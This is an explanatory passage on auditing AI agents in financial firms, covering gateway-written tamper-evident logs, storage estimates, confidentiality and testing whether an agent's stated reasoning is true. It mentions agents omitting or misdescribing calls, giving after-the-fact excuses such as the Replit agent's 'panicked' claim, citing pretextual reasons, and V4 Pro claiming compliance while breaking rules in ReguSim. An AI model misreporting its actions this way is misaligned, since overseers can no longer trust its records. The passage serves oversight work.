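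The gateway that carries out the tool calls should write the log, since an agent could leave out a call or describe it wrongly. The software can make tampering visible by storing in each entry a fingerprint of the previous one. If someone later edits entry 14, its fingerprint no longer matches the copy in entry 15. A person who controls the whole log could recalculate every later fingerprint or delete the last few entries, so the firm should send the latest fingerprint to a separate system every few minutes. SEC rules allow brokers to keep electronic records either in storage that nobody can overwrite or in a system that can recreate an original after someone changes or deletes it.

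An agent that investigates 1,000 breaks a day, with 20 calls per break and five kilobytes per call, produces 100 megabytes of data a day. Over six years of 250 trading days each, that comes to 150 gigabytes, which is cheap to store and fits on a laptop.

Confidentiality is a harder problem because a log of everything an agent reads becomes a second copy of the firm's emails and customer positions. The log can store a reference and a fingerprint instead of the content if the original system keeps every past version. The firm needs full copies only of data that may change or disappear, such as live prices. Access to the log should be at least as restricted as access to the most sensitive data in it.

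### Why a model's explanation is not proof

Investigators can use the record above to establish what the agent read and what it was allowed to do. *AI Agent Observability in Finance*, the November 2026 survey, recommends that they also establish why the agent acted. They can't do that from the record, even if it includes the model's account of its reasoning.

The same model generates that account. An explanation given after an action, such as the Replit agent's statement that it had panicked, is weak evidence of why the model acted. Reasoning written beforehand is better evidence because it can influence the action, but it may omit something that affected the choice or include something that did not. Some suppliers also show customers only a summary of the reasoning.

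An investigator can test an agent's explanation by changing the supposed cause. The agent wrote that it reduced the commission because of the email, so the firm runs the case in a test environment 20 times with the email and 20 times without it. If the agent proposes the reduction 19 times with the email and once without it, the email very probably matters. If it proposes the reduction 18 times without the email, it is probably choosing whatever amount closes the break and mentioning the email as a justification. The firm should then check the agent's other corrections, including those that happened to be right.

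This test shows what usually influences the agent, but it cannot prove what caused the agent's behavior in a particular run. It works only while the firm has access to the same model version and a copy of the original data.

The agent's stated reasoning is still worth keeping as a lead. If the agent wrote that the discount began in March but the date in the email is May, the investigator knows where to look. An incriminating statement, such as a plan to skip a check, deserves more attention than an assurance that the agent followed the rules, because a model can give that assurance while breaking them, as V4 Pro did in ReguSim.
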